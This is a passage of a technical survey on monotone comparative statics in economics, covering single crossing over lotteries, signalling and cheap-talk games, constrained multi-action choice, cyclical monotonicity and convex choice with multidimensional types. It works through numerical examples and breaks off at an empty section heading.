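Quadratic loss expands to −a² + 2θa − θ², which has the required form. A voter's expected payoff from a lottery then depends only on the lottery's mean and the mean of its square. Candidates P and Q both have a mean policy of 1, but P's variance is 3.125 and Q's is 2.5, so all three voters would prefer Q by 0.625. In general, the gain from one lottery over another is a straight line in θ, so it crosses zero at most once.

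To see why other powers fail, take three types. Since f₁ and f₂ are only two functions, there are always weights on the three types, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of each function zero. The same weighted sum of the three types' payoffs then can't depend on the outcome a. For quadratic loss and ideal points of 0, 1 and 2, the weights 1, −2 and 1 work, because

a² − 2(a − 1)² + (a − 2)² = 2

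for every a. With cubes instead of squares, the same weights give 6a − 6 when a is above 2, and no other weights do better. With absolute loss, each type's payoff has a kink at its own ideal point, where the other two are smooth, so they can't cancel it.

Other common payoffs pass the test, including θq − p for a buyer in the screening model and w − e/θ for Spence's worker, even if a given level of education leads to an uncertain wage. The payoff exp(θx), with θ positive, fails. People with this payoff become less risk-averse as θ rises, so their choices between a sure outcome and a lottery move in one direction, but their choices between two lotteries may not move in one direction.

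The theorem also applies to some choices that involve no chance, because the proof relies only on being able to average payoffs. Kartik and colleagues give an example with two streams of payments, one that pays 1 in the first period and 6 in the third, and another that pays 5 in the second. If a person values a payment δ times as much for each period of delay, the first stream is worth 1 + 6δ² and the second 5δ. The second is better only if δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, so patient and impatient people choose the first stream while people in between choose the second.

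How much this matters depends on which lotteries the agent might face. In a *cheap-talk* game, a sender who knows its type sends a costless message to a receiver, who then makes a decision. If the sender doesn't know the receiver's tastes, each message leads to a lottery over decisions. Suppose the sender has the three voters' payoffs, and one message leads to lottery P and the other to Q. Types 0 and 2 then send the same message, and type 1 sends the other. Kartik and colleagues proved that if single crossing over lotteries strictly fails for some pair, such an equilibrium exists for some distributions of types and tastes. Their receivers differ both in a constant bias and in how strongly they respond to the sender's type. If receivers differed only in the bias, first-order stochastic dominance would rank any two of the sender's lotteries, and strictly increasing differences would be enough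 to ensure that the types sending each message form an interval.

### When the receiver of a signal randomises

When one player randomises, the other faces a lottery. Liu and Pei show that this can make single crossing fail in a signalling game, even with only two responses, good and bad. In their example, sending the high signal instead of the low one lowers the high type's payoff by 2 and the low type's by 1. Getting the good response instead of the bad one raises the high type's payoff by 4 and the low type's by 3.

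Both types gain 2 by moving from the low signal and the bad response to the high signal and the good response. For every other upward move, either both types gain or both lose, so strict single crossing holds over pairs of signals and responses. Once the receiver randomises, the size of each gain matters as well as its sign. Suppose the receiver gives the good response with probability 1/3 after the low signal and 2/3 after the high one. Switching from the low signal to the high one then changes the low type's expected payoff by 3/3 − 1 = 0 and the high type's by 4/3 − 2 = −2/3. In equilibrium, the high type always sends the low signal and the low type sends each signal half the time.

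The monotone-supermodular condition from the earlier discussion of signalling rules out this example, because it requires the high signal to lower the high type's payoff by less than the low type's. But the condition guarantees monotone equilibria only when the receiver has two responses. In Liu and Pei's game with three responses, the sender's payoffs are as follows when ε = 0.1.

| Type and signal | Good response | Middle response | Bad response |
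|---|---|---|---|
| High type, low signal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| High type, high signal | 1.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Low type, low signal | 1.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Low type, high signal | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Both types prefer the low signal for any given response, and both prefer better responses. The high signal reduces the high type's payoff by 0.1 less than it reduces the low type's, whatever the response, and each improvement in the response is worth more to the high type. The game therefore satisfies every part of the condition.

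In one equilibrium, however, the high type sends the low signal and the low type sends the high signal. After the low signal, the receiver chooses the middle response, which is its best reply to a high type. After the high signal, the receiver knows it faces a low type and is indifferent among all three responses, and it chooses the good or the bad one with equal probability.

- The high type gets 1 from the low signal. The high signal would bring it (1.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.8.
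- The low type gets (1.7 + 0.4)/2 = 1.05 from the high signal. The low signal would bring it 1.

With the low signal held fixed, replacing the middle response with an even chance of the good and bad ones raises the low type's expected payoff by 0.35 and leaves the high type's unchanged. The low type gains because it doesn't mind the bad response much. Switching to the high signal then lowers the low type's expected payoff by 0.3 and the high type's by 0.2. Overall, the low type gains 0.05 and the high type loses 0.2.

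The proof for two responses fails at the first change because it requires one of the two lotteries over responses to dominate the other. Here neither does, because the gamble gives a higher chance of both the good response and the bad one than the certain middle response does.

Liu and Pei note that the problem doesn't depend on the receiver's indifference among all three responses. Even if the receiver strictly ranks the responses to a low type who sends the high signal, there is an equilibrium in which the low type always sends the high signal and the high type sometimes sends the low one.

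### Two ways to restore the result

Liu and Pei's first repair restricts the receiver's payoff. It assumes that the responses are ranked and that, whatever the receiver believes, its expected payoff strictly rises to a peak and then strictly falls. At most two responses can then be best, and they must be adjacent. The receiver may mix the good response with the middle one, or the middle one with the bad one, but never the good one with the bad one. Any two such mixtures can be ranked by dominance, so the proof for two responses applies.

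A receiver whose payoff has a single peak against each type may still randomise between extreme responses. Suppose the bad, middle and good responses bring the receiver 10, 1 and 0 against one type and 0, 1 and 10 against another. If both types are equally likely, the expected payoffs are 5, 1 and 5, so the receiver may randomise between the bad and good responses. This is again the problem of adding up single-crossing functions, with the response in place of the type. Liu and Pei use a strict version of signed-ratio monotonicity to characterise the receivers who avoid it. A strictly concave payoff is sufficient. For example, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 against one type and 0, 2 and 3 against the other, the expected payoffs are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the receiver chooses the middle response.

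This repair requires the modeller to know a lot about the receiver. Unlike the theorem for two responses, it doesn't extend to a sender who faces many receivers with different tastes. Half of the receivers might choose the good response and half the bad one, which would give the sender the same lottery as in the counterexample.

The second repair restricts the sender's payoff and leaves the receiver free. For a given signal, all types must rank lotteries over responses in the same way, apart from indifference, and higher types must care at least as much about the difference. Liu and Pei call this *increasing absolute differences over distributions*. They proved that it holds exactly when one can write the sender's payoff from signal s and response r as

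f(s, r)v(θ, s) + c(θ, s),

where v is never negative and never falls with type. The shared ranking of lotteries then takes the place of dominance in the proof. The responses themselves no longer need a ranking. Every equilibrium is monotone as long as higher signals are costly for every type and strictly less costly for higher types.

The drawback is that types can't differ in their attitudes to risk over responses. In the counterexample, after the low signal, the low type strictly prefers the gamble to the middle response, while the high type is indifferent. Types may differ in similar ways in many applications. For example, less able workers may have less to lose from a bad job and so be more willing to gamble on a good one.

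Single crossing over all lotteries of signals and responses also makes equilibria monotone, as Kartik and colleagues showed, but it is a different condition from Liu and Pei's. Suppose a job of level r is worth θr to a worker of ability θ, and education s lowers the worker's payoff by s/θ in effort and t(s) in tuition. This payoff satisfies Liu and Pei's condition because all workers rank lotteries over jobs by the expected level. In general it doesn't satisfy the condition of Kartik and colleagues, because it contains three functions of ability (θ, 1/θ and a constant), each multiplying a different function of education and job. Their condition, however, allows types to disagree about which lottery over responses is better, as voters with quadratic losses do.

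## What changes when the agent chooses several actions at once?

A worker may divide effort between two tasks. If higher types get more out of the first task, they will do more of it, but they may do more or less of the second, depending on whether effort on one task raises or lowers the return to effort on the other.

### Two tasks that compete for effort

Let a and b be the effort on the two tasks, and let the payoff be

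θa + b − (a² + b²)/2 − ab/2.

The last term makes each task more tiring when the worker does more of the other. Only the first term contains θ, so the gain from moving to a higher pair (a, b) never falls as θ rises. Increasing differences therefore hold, and so does single crossing. At the best choice, both marginal payoffs are zero, which gives

a = θ − b/2 and b = 1 − a/2.

As θ rises from 1 to 1.5, a rises from 2/3 to 4/3, but b falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

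As with the two managers earlier, this change has a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect raises a to 7/6, holding b at 2/3. It has no direct effect on b, because θ doesn't appear in the second equation. The indirect effect starts with the higher a, which lowers the best b to 5/12, which in turn raises the best a to 31/24, and so on. In total, these responses raise a by another 1/6 and lower b by 1/3.

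Single crossing covers only the direct effect. The payoff isn't quasisupermodular, because raising b can increase the payoff when a is low and reduce it when a is high. Raising b from 1/3 to 2/3 changes the payoff by (1 − a)/6, which is a gain of 1/18 when a is 2/3 and a loss of 1/18 when a is 4/3. In the definition, let x = (2/3, 2/3) and y = (4/3, 1/3). Then f(x) > f(x ∧ y), but the required inequality f(x ∨ y) > f(y) fails for every type, because θ cancels from both comparisons.

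If the last term were +ab/2, so that each task made the other easier, the best choice would rise from (2, 2) to (8/3, 7/3). The direct effect would still add only 1/2 to a, and the rest of the increase would come from the tasks reinforcing each other.

### When the actions share a budget

Even when tasks are complements, a limit on total effort can make effort on one fall as effort on the other rises. Suppose the payoff includes the term ab/2 and total effort cannot exceed 2. The worker then chooses (1, 1) when θ is 1 and (7/6, 5/6) when θ is 1.5. The limit binds in both cases, so more effort on one task means less on the other. The monotone choice theorem doesn't apply because the set of effort pairs within the limit isn't a sublattice.

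The theorem also doesn't cover an increase in the limit. If the limit rises from 5 to 6, the larger set is not above the smaller one in the strong set order. For example, (1, 4) is in the smaller set and (4, 2) is in the larger one, but their join, (4, 4), totals 8, which exceeds 6. The same problem arises with a consumer's budget set when income rises.

Quasisupermodularity does not guarantee that every choice rises when the worker has more total time to divide between tasks. Suppose the payoff is a² + 3b, where a and b are the time spent on the first and second tasks. This payoff is supermodular because neither task affects the return to the other. With a total of 2, the worker chooses (0, 2), for a payoff of 6. With a total of 4, the worker chooses (4, 0), for a payoff of 16. Time on the second task falls from 2 to 0 because the first task has increasing returns, so specialising in it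 gives the higher payoff once there is enough time.

Quah (2007), in *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems*, paired a weaker ranking of choice sets with a stronger condition on payoffs. Suppose we want to know whether b rises, and we compare (1, 4) from the smaller set with (4, 2) from the larger one. The strong set order requires the other two corners of the rectangle, (1, 2) and (4, 4), to be in the smaller and larger sets respectively. Quah moves these two corners towards each other by the same amount k, to (1 + k, 2) and (4 − k, 4), so that the four points form a parallelogram. With k = 2, they become (3, 2), which totals 5 and is in the smaller set, and (2, 4), which totals 6 and is in the larger set.

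The condition on payoffs is that if giving up some a for some extra b raises the agent's payoff when a is low, the same swap also raises it when a is higher. This is enough to show that b rises with the limit.

1. Suppose (1, 4) is a best choice with a limit of 5, and (4, 2) is a best choice with a limit of 6.
2. Since (3, 2) was available under the lower limit, swapping two units of a for two units of b, from (3, 2) to (1, 4), weakly pays.
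3. By the condition, the same swap from (4, 2) to (2, 4) also weakly pays. So (2, 4) is a best choice under the higher limit, and it has as much b as (1, 4).

The strict version of the condition shows that (3, 2) is also a best choice under the lower limit.

This condition holds if the payoff is supermodular and, for a given b, concave in the other actions. By concavity, reducing a by one unit lowers the payoff no more when a is high than when it is low. By supermodularity, an increase in b raises the payoff by at least as much when a is higher. For all the actions to rise, the same must hold with each action in the place of b. The payoff need not be concave in all the actions jointly. For example, the payoff ab meets the condition, although doubling both actions quadruples it.

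For two actions, Quah also states the condition in terms of indifference curves, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. If both actions raise the payoff, the condition holds exactly when the curves become flatter as a increases with b held fixed. In the example with a² + 3b, they become steeper, so the condition fails.

Quah's theorem assumes that the domain of the payoff is convex, so it doesn't cover actions that come only in whole units. It also keeps the payoff fixed while the choice set changes. *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics* (Barthel and Sabarwal 2017) drops both restrictions, but its ranking of budget sets can fail with three or more indivisible goods. Suppose a hat, a left shoe and a right shoe cost 1 each. The hat is worth 1 to a consumer and the pair of shoes is worth 3, but a single shoe is worth nothing. The consumer buys the hat with an income of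 1 but switches to the shoes with an income of 2. Moving part of the way between these bundles would require half a shoe of each kind.

Quah's condition is also stronger than necessary if all the limits are linear. In the original example of competing tasks, with θ = 1 and a limit below 4/3, the worker splits effort equally. Both efforts therefore rise with the limit, although the payoff is not supermodular.

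Dziewulski and Quah (2021), in *Comparative statics with linear objectives*, found the exact condition for a related problem, in which a firm buys the cheapest inputs that produce a given output. They call it the parallelogram property. If the sets of sufficient inputs are convex, it requires that for any inputs x that produce the lower output and x′ that produce the higher one, there are inputs y and y′, sufficient for the lower and higher output respectively, with

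y ≤ x′, y′ ≥ x and x + x′ = y + y′.

Suppose x and x′ are the cheapest ways to produce the lower and higher outputs. Then y costs at least as much as x, and y′ at least as much as x′. The two pairs have the same total cost, so y must cost the same as x, and y′ the same as x′. Therefore y′ is also one of the cheapest ways to produce the higher output, and it uses at least as much of every input as x. The property is also necessary for each input to rise with output at all input prices.

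It covers technologies that Quah's earlier condition excludes, such as min(x₁, x₂ + x₃). It also leads to the result that a rise in the price of an input raises marginal cost at every output if and only if the firm's demand for that input rises with output. So a cheaper input doesn't always lead a firm to produce more.

### Comparing only two problems

Economists often want to know only whether choices rise between two situations, such as a tax and a subsidy, not whether they rise at every step in between. Amir and Rietzke showed that neither situation's payoff, f⁰ or f¹, then has to be quasisupermodular, as long as some quasisupermodular payoff fᶜ lies between them. Here "between" means that any move to higher actions that weakly raises f⁰ also weakly raises fᶜ, and any that weakly raises fᶜ also weakly raises f¹. The same must hold for strict increases.

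Let x be a best choice under f⁰ and y a best choice under f¹, from the same lattice of options.

1. Since x ∧ y was available, f⁰(x) ≥ f⁰(x ∧ y).
2. The move from x ∧ y to x is upward, so it also weakly pays under the middle payoff: fᶜ(x) ≥ fᶜ(x ∧ y).
3. Because fᶜ is quasisupermodular, fᶜ(x ∨ y) ≥ fᶜ(y).
4. The move from y to x ∨ y is also upward, so f¹(x ∨ y) ≥ f¹(y). Hence x ∨ y is a best choice under f¹.

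The strict versions of the same steps show that x ∧ y is a best choice under f⁰. The argument also works if the second choice set is above the first in the strong set order. For smooth payoffs on a box, it is enough that the marginal payoff of every action does not fall from f⁰ to fᶜ or from fᶜ to f¹. The middle payoff fᶜ may be f⁰ or f¹ itself.

Amir and Rietzke use this to compare a monopolist that sells several goods with a planner who maximises welfare, meaning consumers' total benefit minus the cost of production. An extra unit of a good raises welfare by its price minus its marginal cost. It raises profit by the same amount plus the change in revenue on everything the firm already sells, because the extra unit may change the prices of all the goods. The monopolist produces less of every good, in the strong set order, under two conditions:

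- An extra unit of any good never raises the revenue from existing sales.
- Welfare is supermodular, so more of one good never lowers the marginal welfare from another.

The second condition holds if the goods are complements for buyers and making more of one never raises the marginal cost of another. It can also hold for substitutes if producing them together saves enough money.

Suppose a firm makes up to 3 units each of two goods. Their prices are 10 − 2q₁ − q₂ and 10 − 2q₂ − q₁, and the total cost is 6q₁ + 6q₂ − q₁q₂. The marginal welfare from the first good is 4 − 2q₁, and the marginal profit is 4 − 4q₁ − q₂, which is never higher. A planner who maximizes welfare makes 2 units of each good, while a monopolist who maximizes profit makes 0.8 of each. Profit is not quasisupermodular, because raising q₂ from 0.7 to 0.9 increases profit when q₁ is 0 and reduces it when q₁ is 1. But welfare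 is supermodular, so it can serve as the middle payoff.

The first condition is restrictive for complements. It fails if the monopolist sells almost none of one good and a lot of its complement, because an extra unit of the first good raises revenue from the second. The conclusion may still be true. With linear demand and constant marginal costs, for example, the monopolist makes half as much of each good as the planner, provided both make some of every good.

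In another example, a polluting monopolist chooses output and research spending. Its profit is quasisupermodular without any policy, but may not be under an emissions tax or a research subsidy. If emissions depend only on output, the tax makes higher output less attractive and the subsidy makes more research more attractive. The incentive to choose higher levels without either policy therefore lies between the incentives under the tax and the subsidy, and both output and research are higher under the subsidy than under the tax.

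This method doesn't work for the example of competing tasks. Because b falls when θ rises from 1 to 1.5, no quasisupermodular payoff can lie between those of the two types. The method also doesn't show that choices rise throughout a range of types. If the payoff is quasisupermodular only for one type in the middle, every type below it chooses less than every type above it, but the choices of two types on the same side may not be ordered.

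### When the best choices don't form a lattice

Quah explains in *Additional Notes on the Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* that the set of best choices under a budget may have no largest or smallest member. A modeller can still select a best choice at each income so that the quantity of one chosen good never falls as income rises. To make the selection so that no good's quantity falls, Quah also assumes that each set of best choices is convex.

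Without convexity, an agent may have optimal choices that raise each action separately but none that raises them all, as in an example from Dziewulski and Quah. Suppose, for instance, that a firm uses two inputs, and that the cheapest ways to produce a low output are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), while the cheapest ways to produce a higher one are (3, 0) and (0, 3). A firm that starts at (1, 1) can find a cheapest way to produce the higher output that uses more of either input, but none that uses at least as much of both.

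The weak set order requires every old best choice to have a new one at least as high in every action, and every new best choice to have an old one no higher in any action. *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics* compares this order with the strong set order for an agent who chooses two actions, a and b, between 0 and 1 and has the payoff −(a + b − t)². The best choices are all the pairs that add up to t. If t rises from 0.4 to 0.8, every old pair lies below some new pair and every new pair lies above some old pair, so the best choices rise in the weak set order. They don't rise in the strong set order, which would require the join of (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.8) to be a best choice when t is 0.8. That join is (0.4, 0.8), which adds up to 1.2.

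Under the weaker conclusion, the agent can move from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.8), even though it strictly preferred (0.4, 0) to (0, 0) before the change. Under the strong set order, the first action could fall in this way only if (0, 0) had been equally good. The agent's menu also matters. If a can only be 0 or 0.4 and b can only be 0 or 0.8, the unique best choice moves from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.8), and even the weak set order fails.

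The paper shows that when the sets of best choices are lattices, the strong set order adds two requirements to the weak one. The union of the two sets must be a lattice, and a member of one set that lies between two members of the other must belong to both. The paper argues that dropping these requirements is no real loss because both treat the higher and lower sets alike.

The weak set order is most useful for games, where even the strongest results for individual players don't make the whole set of equilibria rise in the strong set order. The older existence proofs require each player's best replies to form a lattice. *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics* replaces this requirement with mild topological conditions and best replies that rise in the weak set order. An equilibrium then exists, and the set of equilibria rises in the weak set order when best replies do. There may be several equilibria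 with none above them, rather than a single highest one.

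## What changes when the agent's type has several dimensions?

Suppose a seller has two goods, and a buyer's type (θ₁, θ₂) lists the buyer's value for each. Type (3, 3) is higher than type (1, 1), but types (1, 3) and (3, 1) cannot be ranked. If each good costs 2 and a buyer may take only one, type (1, 3) takes the second good and type (3, 1) takes the first, so neither chooses more than the other.

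Even when two types can be ranked, the higher one may pay less. Suppose the first good costs 2, the second costs 1, and a buyer may still take only one. Type (3, 1) takes the first good, for a payoff of 1, and pays 2. Type (3, 3) would also get a payoff of 1 from the first good, but it gets 2 from the second, so it takes the second good and pays 1.

### Cycles of imitation

With one-dimensional types and single crossing, a seller can find suitable prices for any allocation that never falls with type. Rochet's *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) gives the condition that replaces this one when types have several dimensions and payoffs are linear in money. Let v(q, θ) be type θ's value for the allocation q, and let qᵢ be the allocation meant for type θᵢ. Suitable prices exist if and only if, for every cycle of types θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ,

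v(q₂, θ₁) + v(q₃, θ₂) + … + v(q₁, θₖ) ≤ v(q₁, θ₁) + v(q₂, θ₂) + … + v(qₖ, θₖ).

This is *cyclical monotonicity*. It requires that no group of types could raise its total value by passing allocations round in a circle.

The condition is necessary because each type in the cycle must not gain by imitating the next. Adding up these constraints cancels every price and leaves the inequality. One can prove that the condition is also sufficient by constructing the rents directly.

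1. Choose a starting type and give it a rent of zero.
2. Take any path of types from there to θᵢ. At each step from one type to the next, write down how much more the next type values the previous type's allocation. Add these amounts up.
3. Let Rᵢ be the largest total over all such paths. It exists because, under cyclical monotonicity, going round a loop never raises the total.
4. One way to reach θᵢ is to take the best path to θⱼ and then step to θᵢ. So Rᵢ ≥ Rⱼ + v(qⱼ, θᵢ) − v(qⱼ, θⱼ), which is the constraint that θᵢ doesn't gain by imitating θⱼ.

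Checking every cycle is a lot of work. For cycles of two types, the condition is the inequality from the two-type argument at the start, which economists call *weak monotonicity*. This inequality is enough when types are one-dimensional and single crossing holds, but not in general, as the following example shows. The seller wants to give option a to type A, option b to type B and option c to type C.

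| Type | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 2 |

No two types can raise their total value by swapping options. For A and B, the intended options are worth 2 + 2 = 4 in total, while the swapped options are worth 3 + 0 = 3. But each type values the next type's option at 1 more than its own, with A following C. To keep the types from switching, b must cost at least 1 more than a, c at least 1 more than b, and a at least 1 more than c, which is impossible.

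### When pairs are enough

Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that weak monotonicity is sufficient if the rule uses finitely many allocations and the set of possible types is convex. Here a type is a list of the agent's values, one for each allocation, and a set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members.

In the example, convexity helps because it makes the failure appear in a pair of types, where previously it appeared only in a cycle of three. If A, B and C are possible types, a convex set must also contain their average, which values each option at 5/3. If the seller gives this average type option a, then type C, who gets c, values a at 1 more than c. The average type values the two equally, so swapping their options would raise their total value by 1. The same problem arises with type A if the average type gets b, and with type B if it gets c.

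Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2010) proved a near-converse in *Monotonicity and Implementability*. Suppose the set of types has at least two dimensions, its closure (the set together with its boundary points) isn't convex, and rules may use lotteries that sometimes select nothing. Then some rule with finitely many allocations passes every pairwise check but has no suitable prices. Their basic example is a plane with a triangular hole. The rule gives a different allocation on each of three regions around the hole, and three types on the borders between regions form a cycle like the one above. If rules can't randomise, passing every pairwise check is still enough to guarantee suitable prices on some non-convex sets.

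The restriction to finitely many allocations also matters. Let types fill the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and suppose the seller wants to give type θ the two qualities

q₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ and q₂ = 1 + θ₂ − θ₁.

Suppose an agent of type (θ₁, θ₂) receives quantities q₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ and q₂ = 1 + θ₂ − θ₁, which the agent values at θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂. If two types differ by d₁ in the first value and d₂ in the second, weak monotonicity requires d₁(d₁ + d₂) + d₂(d₂ − d₁) ≥ 0. The left side equals d₁² + d₂², so every pair of types satisfies the condition. But by the envelope formula, rent rises at the rate q₁ as θ₁ rises and at the rate q₂ as θ₂ rises. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) through (1, 0) therefore raises rent by 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while going through (0, 1) raises it by 3/2 + 3/2 = 3. Type (1, 1) can't have both rents, so no prices make this allocation incentive compatible.

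With a one-dimensional type there is only one route between two types, so this problem can't arise. With several dimensions and payoffs of the form θ · q − p, where θ · q means θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂, an allocation q has suitable prices if and only if some convex rent function has slope q₁ in the θ₁ direction and slope q₂ in the θ₂ direction.

### Convex choice

These results take the payoff as given and identify which allocations can be implemented. Kartik and Kleiner (2026), in *Convex Choice*, instead ask which payoffs make incentive constraints manageable. Their answer is payoffs that satisfy *convex choice*, which means that for any finite menu, the set of types that strictly prefer a given option is convex. If two types both choose an option, so does every type on the line segment between them. Checking two-option menus is enough, because the types that choose an option from a larger menu are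 those that prefer it to each alternative, and intersections of convex sets are convex.

A buyer with payoff θ · q − p has convex choice because, for any two options, the types that prefer one to the other lie on one side of a straight line. The same is true of people who want a policy as close as possible to their ideal point, if they measure straight-line distance. Convex choice fails if they measure city-block distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical gaps. For example, if the policies are at (0, 0) and (2, 1), people with ideal points at (1.4, 0) and (0.4, 2) both prefer the first, at distances of 1.4 against 1.6 and 2.4 against 2.6. But a person halfway between them, at (0.9, 1), prefers the second, at a distance of 1.1 against 1.9.

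The single-crossing property of Milgrom and Shannon doesn't guarantee convex choice when types have several dimensions. Suppose an option costs 1 and is worth θ₁θ₂ to a type with positive θ₁ and θ₂. The gain from buying rises with both θ₁ and θ₂, so if one type buys, any type that is higher in both dimensions also buys. But types (1/4, 3) and (3, 1/4) value the option at 3/4 and refuse it, while the type halfway between them values it at about 2.6 and buys, so the set of types that refuse isn't convex.

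Convex choice does match a *directional* version of single crossing. This version requires each pair of options to have a direction in the space of types such that the sign of the gain from one option over the other never falls as the type moves in that direction, and is the same for all types equally far along it. The types that strictly prefer each option then lie on opposite sides of parallel lines (or planes, in higher dimensions), with any indifferent types in between. The direction may differ from pair to pair. In the two-good example, the choice between the goods depends on θ₁ − θ₂, while the choice between one good and both depends only on the value of the other good.

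Kartik and Kleiner proved that directional single crossing implies convex choice. Conversely, convex choice implies that no pair of options strictly violates directional single crossing. A strict violation means that the strict preference between the two options switches more than once in every direction. The first result follows immediately because half-spaces are convex. The proof of the second uses the theorem that a plane can separate two convex sets that don't overlap. Jean-Michel Grandmont proved a similar result in 1978, under somewhat stronger conditions, for use in voting theory.

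### Checking only nearby types

With one-dimensional types, single crossing lets a seller check only local incentive constraints. For a continuum of types, Kartik and Kleiner call a mechanism locally incentive compatible if every type has a neighbourhood in which it doesn't gain by imitating any other type and no other type gains by imitating it. Their main theorem is that local incentive compatibility implies full incentive compatibility for all mechanisms defined on line segments of types if and only if the payoff has convex choice and satisfies a mild condition on indifference.

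Leaving indifference aside, the argument for sufficiency is short.

1. Take three types in a row on the segment, close enough together for the local constraints to apply, and suppose the mechanism gives them three different options.
2. Suppose the first type preferred the third type's option to its own. By the local constraint, it prefers its own option to the middle type's, so it would also prefer the third option to the middle one.
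3. By its own local constraint, the third type prefers the third option to the middle one too.
4. By convex choice, the middle type would agree with them. But then it would gain by imitating the third type, which its local constraint rules out.
5. So the first type doesn't gain by imitating the third. Repeating the argument covers the whole segment.

To show necessity, let types run from 0 to 1, and suppose those strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 prefer option a″ while the rest prefer a′. A mechanism gives a′ to types up to 1/3 and a″ to everyone else. Types above 2/3 prefer a′, but all their neighbours get a″, so every local constraint holds.

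The condition on indifference deals with cases like this one. Types below 1/2 prefer a′, types between 1/2 and 1 prefer a″, and types 1/2 and 1 are indifferent. Suppose the mechanism gives a′ to type 1 and a″ to all others. Type 1 and its neighbours have no reason to imitate each other, but every type below 1/2 would gain by claiming to be type 1.

A weaker property, *connected choice*, is enough if one checks local constraints in the whole type space instead of on each segment. It requires only that the types that strictly prefer an option form a connected set. Kartik and Kleiner proved that, under technical conditions, connected choice and a similar condition on indifference are together necessary and sufficient for every locally incentive-compatible mechanism with finitely many options to be fully incentive compatible.

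In one example, the types form a disc with a smaller disc inside it. Types in the inner disc prefer a″, and types in the surrounding ring prefer a′. The ring is connected but not convex. If one type in the ring gets a′, its neighbours in the ring must get a′ too, or they would imitate it, and repeating this argument shows that the whole ring must get a′. The argument fails on a line segment that crosses the inner disc, because a mechanism can give a′ to types on the near side of the inner disc and a″ to the rest. A type at the far end of the segment would prefer a′ but has no neighbour who gets it.

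Kartik and Kleiner prefer convex choice because checking one segment between two types is a one-dimensional task, whereas connected choice may require checking every path between them. Their preference is about tractability and doesn't affect the theorem for the whole space.

Carroll (2012), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, represented each type by its list of payoffs from finitely many outcomes and proved that local constraints are sufficient if the set of these lists is convex. Kartik and Kleiner's later theorem covers this case and some that Carroll's can't. If the outcomes are 0, 1/2 and 1, and a type θ between 0 and 1 has the payoff −|x − θ|, convex choice holds even over lotteries, but no rescaling of the payoffs makes the set of lists convex. Absolute loss failed a similar test earlier, when outcomes could be any number. It passes here because, with only three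 outcomes, the gain from one lottery over another has a single kink and takes opposite values at the two ends, so its sign changes at most once. Carroll's approach has the advantage of also covering agents who only rank outcomes, including those with single-peaked rankings.

Preston McAfee and John McMillan proposed a "generalized single-crossing" condition in 1988 and proved that it makes local constraints sufficient when the mechanism is differentiable. Kartik and Kleiner show that this result does not extend to mechanisms that jump. In one case of their counterexample, types run from 0 to 1, and the gain from action 1 over action 0 has the same sign as θ − θ² − 0.16, which is positive only between 0.2 and 0.8. McAfee and McMillan's condition holds, and a mechanism that switches from action 0 to action 1 at θ = 0.2 is locally incentive compatible, but every type above 0.8 wants to imitate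 the types below 0.2.

Convex choice also extends Saks and Yu's theorem. When payoffs are linear in money, convex choice holds exactly when the difference in value between any two allocations is monotone along every line segment of types. If values are also continuous in type, weak monotonicity is sufficient for implementability for any rule with finitely many allocations, even if the allocations aren't numbers or lists of numbers.

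### Lotteries leave few possibilities

A payoff with convex choice over sure outcomes may lose it over lotteries. Suppose outcomes and types both have two positive components, and the payoff is (θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂)². Squaring doesn't affect any choice between sure outcomes, so convex choice holds. But an even chance of (3, 1) and (1, 3) has an expected payoff that is (θ₁ − θ₂)² higher than the payoff from the sure outcome (2, 2). The types that strictly prefer the lottery are therefore those with θ₁ ≠ θ₂, and this set isn't convex.

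| Type | Payoff from (2, 2) | Expected payoff from the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 64 | (100 + 36)/2 = 68 |
| (2, 2) | 64 | (64 + 64)/2 = 64 |
| (1, 3) | 64 | (36 + 100)/2 = 68 |

Types (3, 1) and (1, 3) strictly prefer the lottery, but the type halfway between them is indifferent.

Kartik and Kleiner proved that, under some regularity conditions, directional single crossing over lotteries leaves only two possibilities. Either the preferences are effectively one-dimensional, so that a single weighted sum of the type's components determines every choice, or one can write the payoff in the *affine* form

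v(a) · θ + w(a),

after rescaling each type's payoff in a way that doesn't change its choices. In the one-dimensional case, the earlier theorem on lotteries applies, and each type's payoff is a weighted average of two extreme types' payoffs.

The proof uses the variety of gains that lotteries make possible. Suppose the types fill the whole space and their preferences aren't one-dimensional.

1. There are then two gains, u₁ and u₂, each from one lottery over another, whose lines of indifference aren't parallel. The lines meet at some type θ₀, where both gains are zero.
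2. Take any other type θ₁ and combine the gains into u₂(θ₁)u₁ − u₁(θ₁)u₂. This combination is proportional to the gain from one lottery over another, and it is zero at both θ₀ and θ₁.
3. Under directional single crossing, a gain that is zero at two types is zero at every type between them. So the ratio of u₁ to u₂ is constant along each line segment starting at θ₀.
4. Very close to θ₀, each gain is approximately a linear function of type. The ratio of u₁ to u₂ therefore equals the ratio of two linear functions everywhere, and a single positive rescaling makes both gains linear. A similar argument covers the payoffs from all other options.

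The theorem requires either that types fill the whole space or that the options be varied enough and include one that every type prefers to another. Most models with money meet the second condition. Without these regularity conditions, the result can fail. For example, if both components of the type must be positive, a payoff that depends on the angle of the type, such as arctan(θ₁/θ₂), can satisfy directional single crossing over lotteries without being affine or one-dimensional.

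Theorists who study sellers with several goods had long used the affine form because it was the one they could solve. Kartik and Kleiner's result gives a reason for this. An agent may face lotteries even if the principal never randomises, because the outcome can depend on what other agents report.

### When other agents' reports matter

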